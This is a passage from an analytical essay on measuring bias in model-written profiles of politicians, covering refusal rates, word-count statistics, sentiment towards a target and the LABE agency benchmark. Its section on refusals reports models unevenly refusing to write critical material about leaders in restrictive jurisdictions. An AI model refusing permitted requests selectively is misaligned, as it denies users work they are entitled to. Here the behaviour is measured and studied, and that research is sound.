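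*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) tested whether models favour leaders of their developer's home country and found no statistically significant effect. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, did not seem unduly favourable to Chinese leaders. This is evidence against a simple home-country preference, but it is compatible with the results of Buyl and colleagues. They found their sharpest contrasts when they changed the language along with the developer's country, and many of those contrasts involved dissidents rather than leaders.

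### When the writer rates its own text

Buyl and colleagues had each model rate only its own descriptions. Teuken, a small German model, rated its descriptions "very negative" unusually often. It may have written harsher descriptions than the other models or rated similar ones more harshly, and the ratings cannot distinguish the two. Giving every description to the same rater would remove this ambiguity.

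The rater also sees the person's name, so its rating may reflect associations with Snowden from its training as well as the text. Models rate the same words differently depending on whom they describe. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* found that models assigned more positive sentiment to left-libertarian politicians and more negative sentiment to right-authoritarian ones, and that larger models had stronger biases. *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, from the French research institute CEA-List, reports that changing politicians' names significantly reduced the bias.

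Together, the two weaknesses could make a fair text look slanted. Suppose a model writes equally favourable profiles of two ministers but is biased against one of them. When it rates the profiles, that bias may lower that minister's score. Buyl and colleagues wanted to capture a model's stance in both its writing and its ratings, so combining the two suited their purpose. A test of the text alone needs a separate rater that cannot see the person's name.

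No published study appears to have repeated the full method on newer models. Noels and colleagues reused the existing descriptions to study refusals and omissions, adding new ones only for Gemini. The closest recent studies are by Amayuelas and colleagues, who covered topics rather than people, and the Oversight Board, which covered leaders and governments but asked for criticism and opinions rather than profiles.

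### Working in several languages

Amayuelas and colleagues found that language still matters in newer models. After excluding the variation within each combination, the prompting language accounted for 62 per cent of the remaining variation and the choice of model for only 12 per cent. Most of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language was consistently more conservative than the others. The pattern was similar across models, but they all received the same translated prompts, so some of the effect may come from the translations rather than the languages.

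An evaluator comparing profiles should ask about every person in every language. If the Chinese minister's profile is in Chinese and the Kenyan minister's is in English, any difference between the profiles could come from the language. A native speaker should check the prompts, and a second independent translation would show whether the result depends on the first. Names also need care; Buyl and colleagues took each person's name in each language from Wikidata.

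The same score may mean different things in different languages. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, ratings in Arabic and Chinese were higher on average than in the other languages, and ratings in Russian were the lowest. A "very positive" in Chinese might correspond to a "positive" in English, but the researchers could not be sure. Subtracting the average difference would create false disagreements about someone like Nicholas Winton, who rescued children from the Nazis and whom every model rated "very positive". It is safer to calculate the gap between women's and men's scores within each language and then compare those gaps, because raising every score in a language by the same amount leaves its gap unchanged.

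### Who gets a refusal

Sometimes the model produces no profile at all, as when DeepSeek would not describe the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. Noels and colleagues separate error messages, standard replies that recur word for word, and refusals that the model composes itself. Error messages and standard replies suggest an external filter, while a composed refusal probably comes from the model's training. But the model may also compose a refusal because it lacks information about the person. Noels and colleagues' automatic check also counted Gemini's question about the two Michael Collinses as a refusal.

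Models differed in which people they refused to write about most often. DeepSeek and Qwen refused prompts about people born in China more often than prompts about others, and two Russian models refused prompts about people born in Russia most often. Gemini, with its default filters on, refused prompts about people from the United States and other developed countries most often. Pooling refusals across all the models could therefore cancel out real asymmetries.

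Uneven refusals seem to be a bigger risk for comparisons by region than by gender. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found low refusal rates for requests about Americans, Canadians and French people, and high rates for Mexicans. Every model complied most often with requests about men and women. The study's requests named groups rather than individuals, so an evaluator still needs to check refusals for female and male politicians.

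The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, tested newer models for refusals. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the research, which included a Meta model. In March 2026, the Board sent seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two requests asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for a justification of violence or a joke about it. Each concerned a named leader, an office, an institution or the government in one of ten jurisdictions. The Board received 13,524 responses, and another 476 were missing because of technical failures.

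Of the ten jurisdictions, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no such laws or do not enforce them.

| Share of requests refused | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
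| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justification of violence, or a violent joke | 94% | 92% |

The gap appears only for critical material, so a study that used only requests for opinions would have missed it. The gap also varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. It sometimes wrote that it does not produce such material about any political leader. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests for criticism in permissive jurisdictions and 30 per cent in restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group.

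The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where the laws of the restrictive countries do not apply. It says it cannot determine the cause of the gap. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that many of the effects could come from the companies' carelessness, without any deliberate censorship.

### How the Board labelled refusals

The Board wrote a separate definition of refusal for each request. Refusals included an outright "I can't help with that", a flyer that praised its target, and an opinion that gave both sides without a yes or no. People labelled 1,090 responses, which the Board used to build seven automatic classifiers, one for each request. It then tested the classifiers on 390 other responses. Two people labelled each of these without seeing each other's labels or the classifier's, and they agreed almost perfectly.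 The classifiers matched the final human labels in 380 cases, or 97 per cent. Of the ten errors, five were missed refusals and five were false alarms.

The labels are therefore reliable, but the definition is broad. For profiles, separate labels for outright refusals, evasive answers, admissions of ignorance and descriptions of the wrong person would be more informative. A friendly text written in place of a critical one is also evidence about framing, but labelling it a refusal removes it from the tone scores.

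Even a clear answer can be misleading. The models were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, and the Board counted that advice as favourable to the authorities. But 57 per cent of the explanations for it mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent in permissive jurisdictions, so many of these answers were probably warnings about the danger to protesters.

### What ten jurisdictions can show

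The study has thousands of responses but covers only ten jurisdictions, and the laws vary only by jurisdiction. Asking about Xi Jinping another thousand times would measure the refusal rate for him more precisely, but it would not show how models treat leaders in other restrictive countries.

The Board's analysis allows for this by treating the jurisdiction as a source of variation. The estimated odds of refusal for critical material are 8.6 times as high in restrictive jurisdictions (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 27). That interval is wide for such a large dataset, and more responses from the same ten jurisdictions would narrow it only slightly. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.2. The adjusted figure is larger partly because it compares requests to the same model instead of averaging over models with very different refusal rates.

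The number of ways to group ten jurisdictions limits how much they can establish. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which compares four Chinese and four American models, points out that eight models can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways. Ten jurisdictions can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. The five restrictive jurisdictions ranked first to fourth and sixth in refusal rate for critical material, with Taiwan fifth. Only two of the 252 divisions would rank a chosen group at least that high, so if the label "restrictive" had nothing to do with refusals, a result this strong would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

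Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the laws may still not be the cause. The Board chose the jurisdictions deliberately, and the restrictive ones differ from the others in many ways, including the danger that protesters face. Taiwan's high refusal rate also shows that something besides restrictive laws can raise the rate. A regional comparison of profiles has the same limitation, and covering more countries would help more than collecting more texts from each.

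### Why refusals have to stay in the data

Many evaluations discard refusals and score the rest. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests involving North Koreans and 20 of 60 involving Americans, and none of the seven standard measures of bias reflected this difference. A model can look even-handed in its answers while refusing requests about one group twice as often as another.

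The Board's refusal rates show how large a difference in tone refusals can hide. Suppose evaluators score tone from 0 to 1, and the answered texts average 0.60 in both groups, so the gap appears to be zero. But 14 per cent of the permissive group's texts and 34 per cent of the restrictive group's are missing, and nobody knows what tone they would have had. If all the missing texts in a group would have scored 0, the group's average is the answered share times 0.60. If they would all have scored 1, the average is that figure plus the missing share.

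| Group | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | 0.86 × 0.60 = 0.516 | 0.516 + 0.14 = 0.656 |
| Restrictive | 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.396 | 0.396 + 0.34 = 0.736 |

The restrictive average minus the permissive average could therefore be anything from 0.396 − 0.656 = −0.26 to 0.736 − 0.516 = +0.22, so the answered texts alone cannot show which group the model would have treated more favourably.

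An evaluator can narrow these extreme limits by stating an assumption about the missing texts. For example, if the missing texts would have averaged between 0.4 and 0.8, the gap lies between about −0.10 and +0.10.

The width of the range is the sum of the two refusal rates, here 0.14 + 0.34 = 0.48. The range is much narrower for ordinary requests for a description. If both groups had the 3.3 per cent refusal rate that Noels and colleagues found, the gap could be at most 0.033 in either direction.

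Repeating a refused request until the model answers replaces a typical response with an unusual one, so only technical failures justify a second attempt. A study of profiles should report each group's refusal rate next to its tone scores, along with the range of possible tone gaps between groups.

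## Comparing trait words

The simplest way to compare the profiles is to count the trait words in each group's texts. Counting takes little effort, and anyone can check the result. But the evaluator has to decide which words describe the person being profiled, and then how large a difference in counts deserves attention.

### From text to counts

The first step is to keep only the trait words that describe the subject of the profile. For example, an invented profile of Hanna Reske might say, "Hanna Reske, a tireless negotiator, succeeded the brilliant but abrasive Karl Voss, and colleagues call her warm." A program that counts every trait word would attribute "brilliant" and "abrasive" to Reske, although they describe Voss.

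A dependency parser, software that identifies which word each other word in a sentence modifies, helps with this. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, a study of about 14 million comments, kept the nouns, adjectives and adverbs that its parser linked directly to a politician. That rule would correctly leave "brilliant" with Voss, but it would miss "tireless", which modifies "negotiator" rather than Reske's name. Profiles contain many such phrases, so the evaluator should also follow indirect links and use software that matches pronouns to names. Someone should check a sample from each group by hand, because the software may make more mistakes with names that are rare in its training data, which would create a false gap between regions.

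The next step is to reduce words to their base forms, so that "negotiates" and "negotiated" count as one word. This matters more in languages where adjectives have gender. French uses "beau" for a man and "belle" for a woman, and a program that treats them as different words will find a difference that is only grammatical. The evaluator should keep adjectives and verbs apart, since "determined" is praise as an adjective but not as a form of the verb "determine".

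Some words merely state a person's gender. In the Reddit comments, one of the study's measures ranked "chairwoman" as the word most closely linked to women, which isn't evidence of slant. Replacing such words with neutral ones ("actress" with "actor", "chairwoman" with "chair") is better than deleting them, because deletion would remove words from women's profiles that men's profiles keep. "Mother" and "father" also carry information about family, so they need to be counted separately.

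The form of a person's name is also worth recording. Reddit users called male politicians by surname alone in 70 per cent of cases and female politicians in 22 per cent. They used the first name alone in 2 per cent of cases for men and 25 per cent for women. These figures count comments rather than politicians, so a good part of the gap could come from a few much-discussed women, such as Hillary Clinton, who shares a surname with a former president.

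### Fixed word lists

An evaluator can count words from a predefined list or search for whichever words differ between the texts. A list measures a specific quality, such as ability, but misses any word not on it.

A short word list can miss most of the words people use to describe social groups. In *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) started with 341 words that psychologists had used to measure sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs. They then asked 201 people for single words about groups such as the elderly and the wealthy. The 341 words covered only 20 per cent of the answers. The list included "thief" but not "robber", for example. The researchers used WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and opposites, to expand the list to 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries. These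 covered 77 per cent of the same answers and 84 per cent of answers from a new group.

Words in the main dictionaries have a direction as well as a topic. "Friendly" and "unfriendly" both belong to sociability, at opposite ends. An evaluator can therefore measure separately how often profiles discuss ability and whether they credit the person with it or deny it. Direction differs from favourability, since "aggressive" is unfavourable but high in assertiveness. *The big two dictionaries* (Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2019) offers word lists for agency and communion, but Nicolas and colleagues point out that these cover only the high end. Calling a minister "timid" would therefore not lower a profile's agency score.

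The test closest to scoring profiles used 500 newspaper obituaries. Two people rated how able and sociable each of the deceased seemed, among other traits, and Nicolas and colleagues compared the ratings with the dictionary scores.

| Dictionary | Correlation with human ratings | Consistency of the two raters (1 = perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Sociability | 0.34 | 0.46 |
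| Assertiveness | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Morality | 0.26 | 0.33 |

These correlations are modest, partly because the raters often disagreed. The usual correction divides each correlation by the square root of the raters' consistency, which gives about 0.55 for both ability and assertiveness. Even then, the dictionary scores would account for only about 30 per cent of the variation between texts. I would trust these scores when averaged over hundreds of profiles, but not for a single profile.

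The test words came from American participants describing American groups, so the dictionaries' coverage may differ for other regions. Before comparing regions, an evaluator should check what share of the trait words in each region's profiles the dictionaries cover. If the dictionaries cover 80 per cent of the words about European ministers and 60 per cent of those about African ministers, the European ministers could seem to get more praise for ability even if the model treats both groups alike.

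### Searching for whichever words differ

An open search compares every word in the two sets of texts and ranks them by how much their use differs. The simplest measure is the odds ratio. If a word appears y_A times among the n_A words about group A, and y_B times among the n_B words about group B, then

odds ratio = [y_A / (n_A − y_A)] ÷ [y_B / (n_B − y_B)]

A ratio of 1 means no difference. This is the measure that Wan and colleagues used for the letters about Kelly and Joseph.

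Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often a word w appears in texts about group g with how often it appears overall:

PMI(w, g) = ln [p(w, g) / (p(w) × p(g))] = ln [p(w | g) / p(w)]

Here p(w, g) is the probability that a word drawn at random from all the texts is w and comes from a text about group g. PMI is zero if the word is as common in texts about that group as in all the texts, and positive if it is more common.

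Suppose a model has written 50,000 words about women and 50,000 about men. "Compassionate" appears 60 times for women and 30 times for men, and "indomitable" appears 4 times for women and once for men. The odds ratios are about 2 and 4. The PMI with women is ln(0.0012/0.0009) = 0.29 for "compassionate" and ln(0.00008/0.00005) = 0.47 for "indomitable". Both measures rank "indomitable" as more strongly associated with women, although it appears only five times. If one of its four uses for women had been for a man instead, the counts would have been 3 and 2.

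*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows the same fault in US Senate speeches about abortion. The odds that a Republican used a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense. But the figure for "April" was even higher, at 7.4. Ranking words by the plain difference in frequency has the opposite fault, since it puts very common words such as "the" and "to" at the top.

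Two popular fixes don't solve the problem. One deletes common words, but in these speeches that would remove "her", which mattered a great deal in a debate about abortion. The other drops words below a minimum count, but then the top of the list fills with words that only just passed it.

### The log-odds ratio with a prior

Monroe and colleagues divide the logarithm of the odds ratio by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance. They also add some imaginary text to each group before counting. This text serves as a Dirichlet prior, which represents what one expects before seeing the data.

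δ = ln [(y_A + α_w) / (n_A + α_0 − y_A − α_w)] − ln [(y_B + α_w) / (n_B + α_0 − y_B − α_w)]

variance of δ ≈ 1 / (y_A + α_w) + 1 / (y_B + α_w)

z = δ / √variance

The prior adds α_0 imaginary words to each group, and α_w of them are the word being compared. With a negligible prior, "compassionate" has δ = ln 2 = 0.69 and a variance of 1/60 + 1/30 = 0.05, so z is 0.69/0.22, or about 3.1. "Indomitable" has δ = ln 4 = 1.39 and a variance of 1/4 + 1/1 = 1.25, so z is about 1.2, and the word now ranks below "compassionate", as it should.

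The prior pulls each word's estimated rate in both groups towards its rate in the two sets of texts combined. For example, it might add 10,000 imaginary words to each group, with every word as common as it is in the combined texts.

| Word | Ratio without prior | Ratio with prior | z without prior | z with prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Compassionate" (60 against 30) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
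| "Indomitable" (4 against 1) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The prior also keeps the odds ratio finite for words that appear in only one group. A word used 4 times for women and never for men has an infinite odds ratio without a prior, and a ratio of 11 with this one. In the abortion speeches, a prior based on general Senate speech moved "the", "of" and "be" out of the top Republican words and brought in "infant", "alive" and "brutal".

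Evaluators choose the size of the prior, and their choice can change the conclusion. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), a study of caste and religion in model-written stories, used all its stories together as the prior. Doing the same here would add 100,000 imaginary words to each group and lower z for "compassionate" from 3.1 to 1.8, below the usual single-word threshold of 1.96. The order of the words would stay the same, but fewer might pass the threshold, so evaluators should fix the prior in advance and report its size. They also need a stricter threshold when they test thousands of words, since about one in twenty would pass 1.96 by chance.

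### Counting people as well as words

The z of 3.1 is valid only if the 60 uses of "compassionate" are 60 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each group has 25 people, and the model writes twenty 100-word profiles of each person. One of the women calls herself a "compassionate conservative", and the model uses the phrase twice in every profile of her, so she accounts for 40 of the 60 uses.

The apparent slant towards praising women's warmth comes from one politician's slogan. Without her, the word appears 20 times in 48,000 words about women and 30 times in 50,000 words about men, so it is more common for men. If those 20 uses concern 12 women and the 30 uses concern 16 men, then the model calls 13 of the 25 women compassionate, counting her, and 16 of the 25 men.

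The Reddit study had this problem with real politicians. Ordinary PMI linked "Somalian" and "Cherokee" to women. The first came from Ilhan Omar, a congresswoman born in Somalia, and the second from Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom critics had attacked for claiming Cherokee ancestry. The study therefore replaced counts of words with counts of people:

PMI_e(w, g) = ln [e(w, g) × E / (e(w) × e(g))]

E is the number of politicians, e(g) is the number in group g, e(w) is the number anyone described with the word w, and e(w, g) is the number in group g anyone described with w. In the example above, the measure gives ln(13 × 50 / (29 × 25)) = −0.11 for women, compared with +0.29 for ordinary PMI. With this measure, "Somalian" and "Cherokee" dropped out of the top ten, while "pantsuit" stayed.

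Counting people instead of uses also has drawbacks. It treats one use of a word the same as forty, and people with more text about them are more likely to be described with any given word, so everyone needs the same amount of text. The Reddit study also left out words with fewer than three uses for either gender. This removes words that appear by chance, but also any word that writers use for only one gender, which might be the clearest slant. I'd report both kinds of count and check whether the gap remains when each person in turn is left out.

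### A study of 250,000 politicians

The largest study of the words that language models link to politicians is *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, by Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023). They used about 250,000 names from Wikidata, with roughly four men for every woman, and worked in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They tested six model architectures released between 2018 and 2020, including BERT and RoBERTa, in English-only and multilingual versions. Most of these models learned by filling in hidden, or masked, words in existing sentences.

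The researchers gave each model a politician's name with a blank next to it and collected the most probable words for the blank. For each name, they kept the top 20 verbs, plus the top 20 adjectives in English or the top 100 in the other languages. They reduced these words to their base forms and calculated PMI. A second statistical model, which also sorted the words by sentiment, gave similar results.

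In English, the words most strongly linked to women included "blonde", "fragile", "beautiful", "divorced" and "pregnant". Those linked to men included "bolshevik", "capitalist" and "fascist", as well as favourable words such as "bold" and "independent". The multilingual models similarly linked women to many words about appearance, and men to words such as "knowledgeable" and "serious". Larger models were not consistently more biased than smaller ones, though even the largest was very small by current standards.

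PMI scores are easy to misread when groups differ in size, because the smaller group has a higher maximum score. About 82 per cent of the English names belonged to men, so a word that appeared only with men could score no more than ln(1/0.82) = 0.2, while the maximum for women was about 1.7. "Capitalist" scored 0.2 for men and "blonde" scored 1.7 for women, so both words were close to their limit. The log-odds ratio doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it for groups of different sizes.

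Stańczak and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 adjectives most strongly linked to each gender were positive and how many were negative. The table below adds up their published estimates for the smaller multilingual models, with BERT as the architecture.

| Language | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 40% | 30% | 19% | 25% |
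| Arabic | 31% | 33% | 40% | 35% |
| French | 33% | 39% | 32% | unclear |
| Hindi | 30% | 35% | 32% | 30% |
| Spanish | 28% | 29% | 48% | 41% |
| Russian | 29% | 30% | 25% | 28% |
| Chinese | 28% | 27% | 46% | 45% |

The words linked to women were more favourable than those linked to men in English, but less favourable in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. In Russian, words linked to women were more often positive and also more often negative than those linked to men. Chinese showed no clear pattern. The printed figure for positive words about women in French implies a share of about zero, so it is probably a misprint.

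The reversal is somewhat uncertain because most of the gaps outside English are only a few percentage points. The researchers labelled the words with a separate sentiment list for each language. In tests, these lists lost the most accuracy in French, with smaller losses in Hindi and Chinese. French and Hindi are also the languages in which negative words about women stand out most. Some English labels are strange too, such as "pregnant" and "translucent" being listed as positive words for women.

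### Why filling a blank differs from writing a profile

A model that fills a blank only has to find a word that could plausibly appear next to the name, even if the word doesn't describe the person. The words linked to women in English included "misty", "stormy" and "bella", all of which are also women's first names, so the models may have been completing a name. The words linked to men included "hilly" and "bottled", which are unlikely descriptions of a politician.

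A profile also depends on choices that filling in a single blank doesn't test, such as which facts to include and what to put first. A model that ranks "fragile" highly next to a woman's name may never use the word in a profile, particularly if its developer has trained it to be polite. The study also didn't match women and men on office or career. It is good evidence that these older models had absorbed gendered associations with politicians and that the results depend on the language of the test, but it doesn't show how often a current model would call a female finance minister warm.

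### Where word counts go wrong

Negation is the most obvious way a count of trait words can mislead. "Nobody would call her brilliant" contains an ability word but denies the ability. "Surprisingly capable" also contains one, but it implies that the ability was unexpected. If a model used that phrase mostly about women, a simple count would show women getting more credit for ability. Irony causes the same error, as in "the genius who doubled the national debt". Scoring whole sentences can catch some of these cases. For word counts, the best protection is to read a random sample of the uses behind every large gap.

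Other words change meaning with the office. "Independent" is on the agentic list from the psychology letters, but an independent senator may simply have no party. "Conservative" probably places a minister on the political right, but may describe a central banker who is cautious. Titles such as "leader" and "chief" also suggest agency, although they only state the job. *Leader Descriptions and Evaluations From 1953 to 2019* (2025), a study of leaders' obituaries, repeated its analysis with leadership titles added to its agency dictionary. An evaluator could do the same with profiles to see whether a gap depends on titles.

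Translating a word list creates further errors. Stańczak and colleagues point out that "Obama está bueno" in Spanish suggests that he is good-looking, although "bueno" means "good". They also list "serious" as a negative word for male politicians in French. If the original was "sérieux", it is often praise, because it can mean "reliable". Native speakers should draw up or correct the list for each language, with examples of how people use the words about politicians.

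In comparisons by region, the biggest risk is mistaking topic for tone. The Reddit study scored comments with a dictionary that rates words from 0 to 1 for pleasantness and for power. "Kill" gets 0.05 for pleasantness and 0.74 for power. Any accurate profile of a finance minister whose country is at war will contain many such words, so the scores will make the text seem hostile and the minister domineering, even if the model praises everything the minister did.

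Counting only the words that describe the minister removes most of this effect. Comparing texts on the same subject also helps. Monroe and colleagues compared speeches within one topic at a time, and when they looked for differences between how women and men spoke about abortion, they compared only Democrats. An evaluator could likewise ask for profiles that cover only the ministers' budgets, or compare ministers from countries at war with one another. Some words will still be hard to classify. "Defiant" describes the minister, but it rarely fits someone whom nobody has attacked.

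## Scoring tone, agency and competence in sentences

Word counts can go badly wrong when a person's work is grim. This invented profile describes a war-crimes prosecutor:

> Mira Kovel spent nine years investigating massacres and torture. She persuaded terrified witnesses to testify and put four murderers in prison.

"Massacres", "torture", "terrified", "murderers" and "prison" are all negative words. A program that measures general sentiment, the overall mood of a text, would probably rate the profile as hostile, although most readers would finish it admiring Kovel. The opposite error is just as easy to make. "Everyone celebrated the brilliant rescue plan that Voss had tried to block" is a cheerful sentence that makes Voss look bad.

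### Sentiment towards a target

Sentiment towards a target is the attitude a text expresses towards one person or thing, so one sentence can have several scores. For example, "Kovel exposed the general's lies" is favourable to Kovel and unfavourable to the general. When the target is the person profiled, sentiment towards them is tone measured sentence by sentence, and it is close to what Sheng and colleagues called regard.

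The scorer has to separate a person from their circumstances. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) notes that a passage about someone in hardship has a negative tone even when the speaker's view of that person is neutral. The scorer also has to separate the target from the speaker. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026) gives the example "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", in which the negative words are the party Plaid Cymru's criticism of a policy, not criticism of the party. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label such mentions, and its author agreed with 92 per cent of the labels in a sample of 50. The model sometimes chose the wrong party when a passage named several.

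Older systems made this mistake far more often. *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (Hamborg, Donnay and Gipp, 2021) tested three systems on sentences from American political news. In a sample of the best system's errors, 40 per cent of the sentences expressed the predicted sentiment towards someone other than the target. All three systems also did worse on news than on product reviews or tweets, because journalists seldom state their opinion of a person outright.

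Hamborg and Donnay (2021), in *NewsMTSC*, examined how news sentences convey an opinion of a person. In a sample of 50 sentences, 21 conveyed it through quotations, 12 through something that happened to the person, 8 through the person's own actions and only 7 through loaded words. Profiles written by language models are probably similar, so a scorer has to read verbs and quotations as well as adjectives. Quoted opinions should have a separate code, since the model includes them without stating them as its own.

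Tone, agency and competence need separate labels because they can move independently.

| Sentence | Tone towards the minister | Agency | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Tolk has halved the deficit." | Favourable | High | Credited |
| "The deficit has fallen during Reske's time in office." | Slightly favourable | None | Not mentioned |
| "Tolk ignored his advisers and lost the vote." | Unfavourable | High | Denied |
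| "Reske's staff adore her." | Favourable | None | Not mentioned |

### What verbs imply about people

A connotation frame records what a verb implies about the people involved in an action. In *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) built frames for two qualities, power and agency. Power compares the authority of the agent, who performs the action, with that of the theme, the person or thing the action affects. Agency is whether the action makes the agent seem powerful, decisive and able to advance their own story.

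One of their examples is "He implored the tribunal to show mercy." An evaluator would label it in these steps:

1. Find the verb and reduce it to its base form, "implore".
2. Find the agent ("he") and the theme ("the tribunal").
3. Label power. Someone who implores depends on the other party's decision, so the agent has less power than the theme.
4. Label agency. This is harder, because he takes the initiative but cannot bring about the result himself. "The princess waited for her prince" is a clearer case of low agency.
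5. Assign the labels to the person the profile is about. In a profile of the man, this sentence counts as low power. In a profile of the tribunal's judge, it counts as high power.

Replacing "implored" with "demanded" reverses the power label, even though the man wants the same thing. Political writing offers many such choices. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) notes that "defeated" implies power and agency while "survived" suggests vulnerability. A profile could accurately report that Tolk defeated a no-confidence motion or that Reske survived one.

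Sap and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each of 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency. The workers saw placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so that a character's gender could not influence them. Any two workers chose the same label only 56 per cent of the time for power and 51 per cent for agency, but they rarely chose opposite labels. If a middle label counts as agreeing with either side, agreement rises to 96 and 94 per cent. The frames are therefore more reliable for clear cases such as "dominate" and "obey" than for verbs like "implore".

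Applied to 772 film scripts, the frames showed that men had more high-agency verbs and women had more low-agency ones, after adjusting for how much text each character had. But 78 per cent of the verbs on the list have high agency, so almost anyone who is often the subject of a sentence will collect many high-agency labels. An evaluator should compare the share of high-agency verbs and also count how often the person is the agent. For example, a minister gets no label from "the deficit has fallen", because the deficit is the agent.

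*Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) lists the main weaknesses of these lexicons: they omit many verbs, rely on artificial examples, and give each verb the same score in every context. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) addressed the last two by showing annotators 300 verbs, each in three newspaper contexts, in English, Spanish and Russian.

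Sentence structure causes other errors. In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020), a program assigned high agency to gay people because "homosexual" appeared in the subject of "violate", although the full subject was homosexual relationships. A program could make the same mistake with "Reske's critics attacked the budget" and attribute the attack to Reske.

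### The LABE benchmark

A classifier can label a whole sentence without looking up its verb. Wan and Chang trained one for LABE, the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, 2024). LABE has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. Each prompt states an invented person's name, race and gender. Biography and letter prompts add one of five ages and one of twelve occupations, while review prompts add one of fifteen academic departments.

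LABE uses a classifier to label every sentence as agentic or communal, then subtracts the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. In ChatGPT's biographies of men, 42.5 per cent of sentences were agentic and 57.5 per cent communal, a gap of −15.0 points. For women the gap was −23.4 points, so the two groups differed by about 8.5 points.

That figure counts the same difference twice. Every sentence gets one of two labels, so each extra agentic sentence means one fewer communal sentence. The share of agentic sentences differed by only 4.2 points.

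Wan and Chang tested a version of GPT-3.5 and small versions of Mistral and Llama 3. The table shows how many points larger the gap was for men than for women.

| Text | Comparison texts | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Professor reviews | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

Every difference favours men. Wan and Chang's comparison with human writers is weak for all three kinds of text, though they conclude from it that models are more biased. In biographies, two of the three models showed a smaller difference than the human texts, which also covered other occupations. In student reviews of professors, the difference ranged from 44 points in favour of men in accounting to 21 in favour of women in fine arts, and some departments had as few as ten reviews of women.

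Models also wrote the "human" letters. Wan and Chang could not find a public set of real letters, so they used letters that models had written from detailed biographies for the earlier Kelly and Joseph study. That row therefore compares model-written letters based on many facts with ones based on almost none. The difference is smaller in the first set, possibly because more facts leave less room for stereotypes, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

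### Variance across groups

LABE's main score is the variance of the gap across groups. With two groups, it equals half the squared difference between their gaps. For ChatGPT's biographies, that is 8.5² / 2, or about 36. The published figure is 38, probably because Wan and Chang averaged the variance over three runs.

When there are many groups, the variance between them is a convenient single number. With four races and two genders, it was highest in Llama 3's professor reviews, at 125. In those reviews, 30 per cent of sentences about Black women were agentic, compared with 47 per cent of those about Asian men.

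Squaring exaggerates large differences, though, and hides their direction. When Wan and Chang told the models to avoid bias, the gap between the sexes in ChatGPT's professor reviews reversed. Men had the higher share of agentic sentences before the instruction (36 per cent against 33), and women did afterwards (43 against 41). The variance fell from 22 to 16, which looks like a modest improvement and doesn't show the reversal. An evaluator should report each group's average alongside any variance.

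### What 91.69 per cent accuracy means

Wan and Chang compared their classifier with three other methods on 373 test sentences.

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Matching words from agentic and communal lists | 46.65% |
| General sentiment | 52.28% |
| Earlier classifier, from Wan and colleagues | 66.49% |
| New classifier | 91.69% |

The test set had 199 agentic and 174 communal sentences. A program that answered "agentic" every time would score 53.35 per cent, so general sentiment was no help. Answering "communal" every time would score 46.65 per cent and match the published F1 score, another measure of accuracy, for word matching as well as its percentage. Word matching therefore seems to have answered "communal" every time, perhaps because it found no listed words and fell back on a default. This shows how little of the text a short list can cover, but not how accurate word lists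 are when they find a match.

The earlier classifier's result matters because the Kelly and Joseph study used that classifier to find the agency gap in its letters. Hossain and colleagues used the new classifier on their student career plans.

The new classifier was scored on unusually easy sentences. Wan and Chang took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one twice, once to sound agentic and once to sound communal. Two people checked the labels, and Wan and Chang removed ambiguous sentences. The same process produced the training data, so the classifier may partly have learned how GPT-3.5 writes agentic and communal sentences.

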